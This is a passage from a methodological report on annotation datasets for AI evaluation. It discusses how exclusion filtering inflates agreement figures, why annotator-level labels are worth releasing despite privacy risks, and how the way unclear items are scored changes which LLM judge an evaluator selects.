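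Evaluators who report the excluded share also have to state which cases the metric was meant to cover. As Li points out, a published file of 700 cases looks the same whether a filter removed 300 from a set of 1,000 or the evaluator drew 700 from it at random. A random sample would still represent the whole set.

How to read an agreement figure also depends on the exclusion rule. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and attribute it partly to removing outlying annotations and high-disagreement pairs. Yu and colleagues set a better example in their test of responsibility and blame. They report agreement before filtering (a kappa of 0.826), the number of questions removed, and the composition before and after, and they state that the remaining questions are cases on which the experts agreed.

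A higher agreement figure after filtering doesn't correct the earlier one. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) describes three annotators who worked on labelling the emotions in 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labelled only 184 passages. On those passages, the other two had an agreement score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 on the whole book. The third annotator had apparently chosen passages that were easier to agree about, so 0.49 measures agreement on those passages and not on the whole book.

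### Releasing individual annotations

Individual annotations are the most useful item on the list, because readers can calculate most of the others from them. Releasing them can also take little work. Zhang and colleagues published the HelpSteer2 annotations that the standard version left out, with the support of the dataset's creators and without collecting any new judgments.

Readers of the standard version could not have learned how often annotators diverged, or why. Zhang and colleagues' table of reward-model results by agreement level is also a good template, because it gives the number of pairs at each level along with the score. Readers need the pair counts to calculate W and judge the sampling error.

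*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of release: one label per case, the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's labels under an anonymous code, and those labels with information about the annotators' backgrounds. Shares are enough to find the contested cases, but readers need individual labels to find out whose views the majority label leaves out. In one dataset, 1,481 annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the majority labels agreed very poorly with about a third of them. Some of these people may have been careless, but agreement was also lower on average for Black annotators (0.37) than for White annotators (0.42), a difference readers could not discover without the background information.

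Publishing that information next to people's answers could also make some annotators easy to identify. The same dataset had only two Middle Eastern annotators and one who identified as non-binary. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing anonymous individual labels, and adding background information only when developers can do so responsibly.

The records should distinguish a missing answer from a negative one. If blanks count as "no emotion", the Hemingway annotator who labelled 184 passages seems to disagree with the others about almost everything. Agreement with one colleague is 0.08 on the whole book but 0.39 on the labelled passages. Similarly, if two annotators prefer response A, one prefers B and one skips the question, A wins by two votes to one. Counting the skip as a vote for B would make it a tie.

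Individual codes also show how differently people use a scale. In another dataset, Öhman and colleagues found one rater who chose nearly two more emotions per text than other raters of the same texts. An evaluator of preference data could make the same kind of comparison to find annotators who nearly always give extreme ratings, before those ratings dominate an average.

### Results under a second treatment

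A second treatment can change which system an evaluator chooses, even when the first looks like a routine check. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing a language model to judge whether text is toxic. The usual method picks the judge that agrees most with a single human label per item. The paper's alternative allows for items on which more than one rating is reasonable. Across five commercial models, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by the alternative.

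The difference arises because people and models can answer unclear items in opposite ways when a form forces them to choose. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear and the other 40 could reasonably count as toxic or not. Human raters forced to pick one answer always call those 40 toxic. Judge A gets 50 of the clear comments right and calls all 40 unclear ones toxic. Judge B gets all 60 clear comments right and calls all 40 unclear ones non-toxic.

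| Scoring | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the single human label | 90% | 60% |
| Accepting either answer on unclear comments | 90% | 100% |

The usual method selects the judge that makes ten clear mistakes over the one that makes none. To avoid this, an evaluator can let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. For an existing dataset, collecting such answers on a random sample of items would show whether the rating form affects which judge is chosen.
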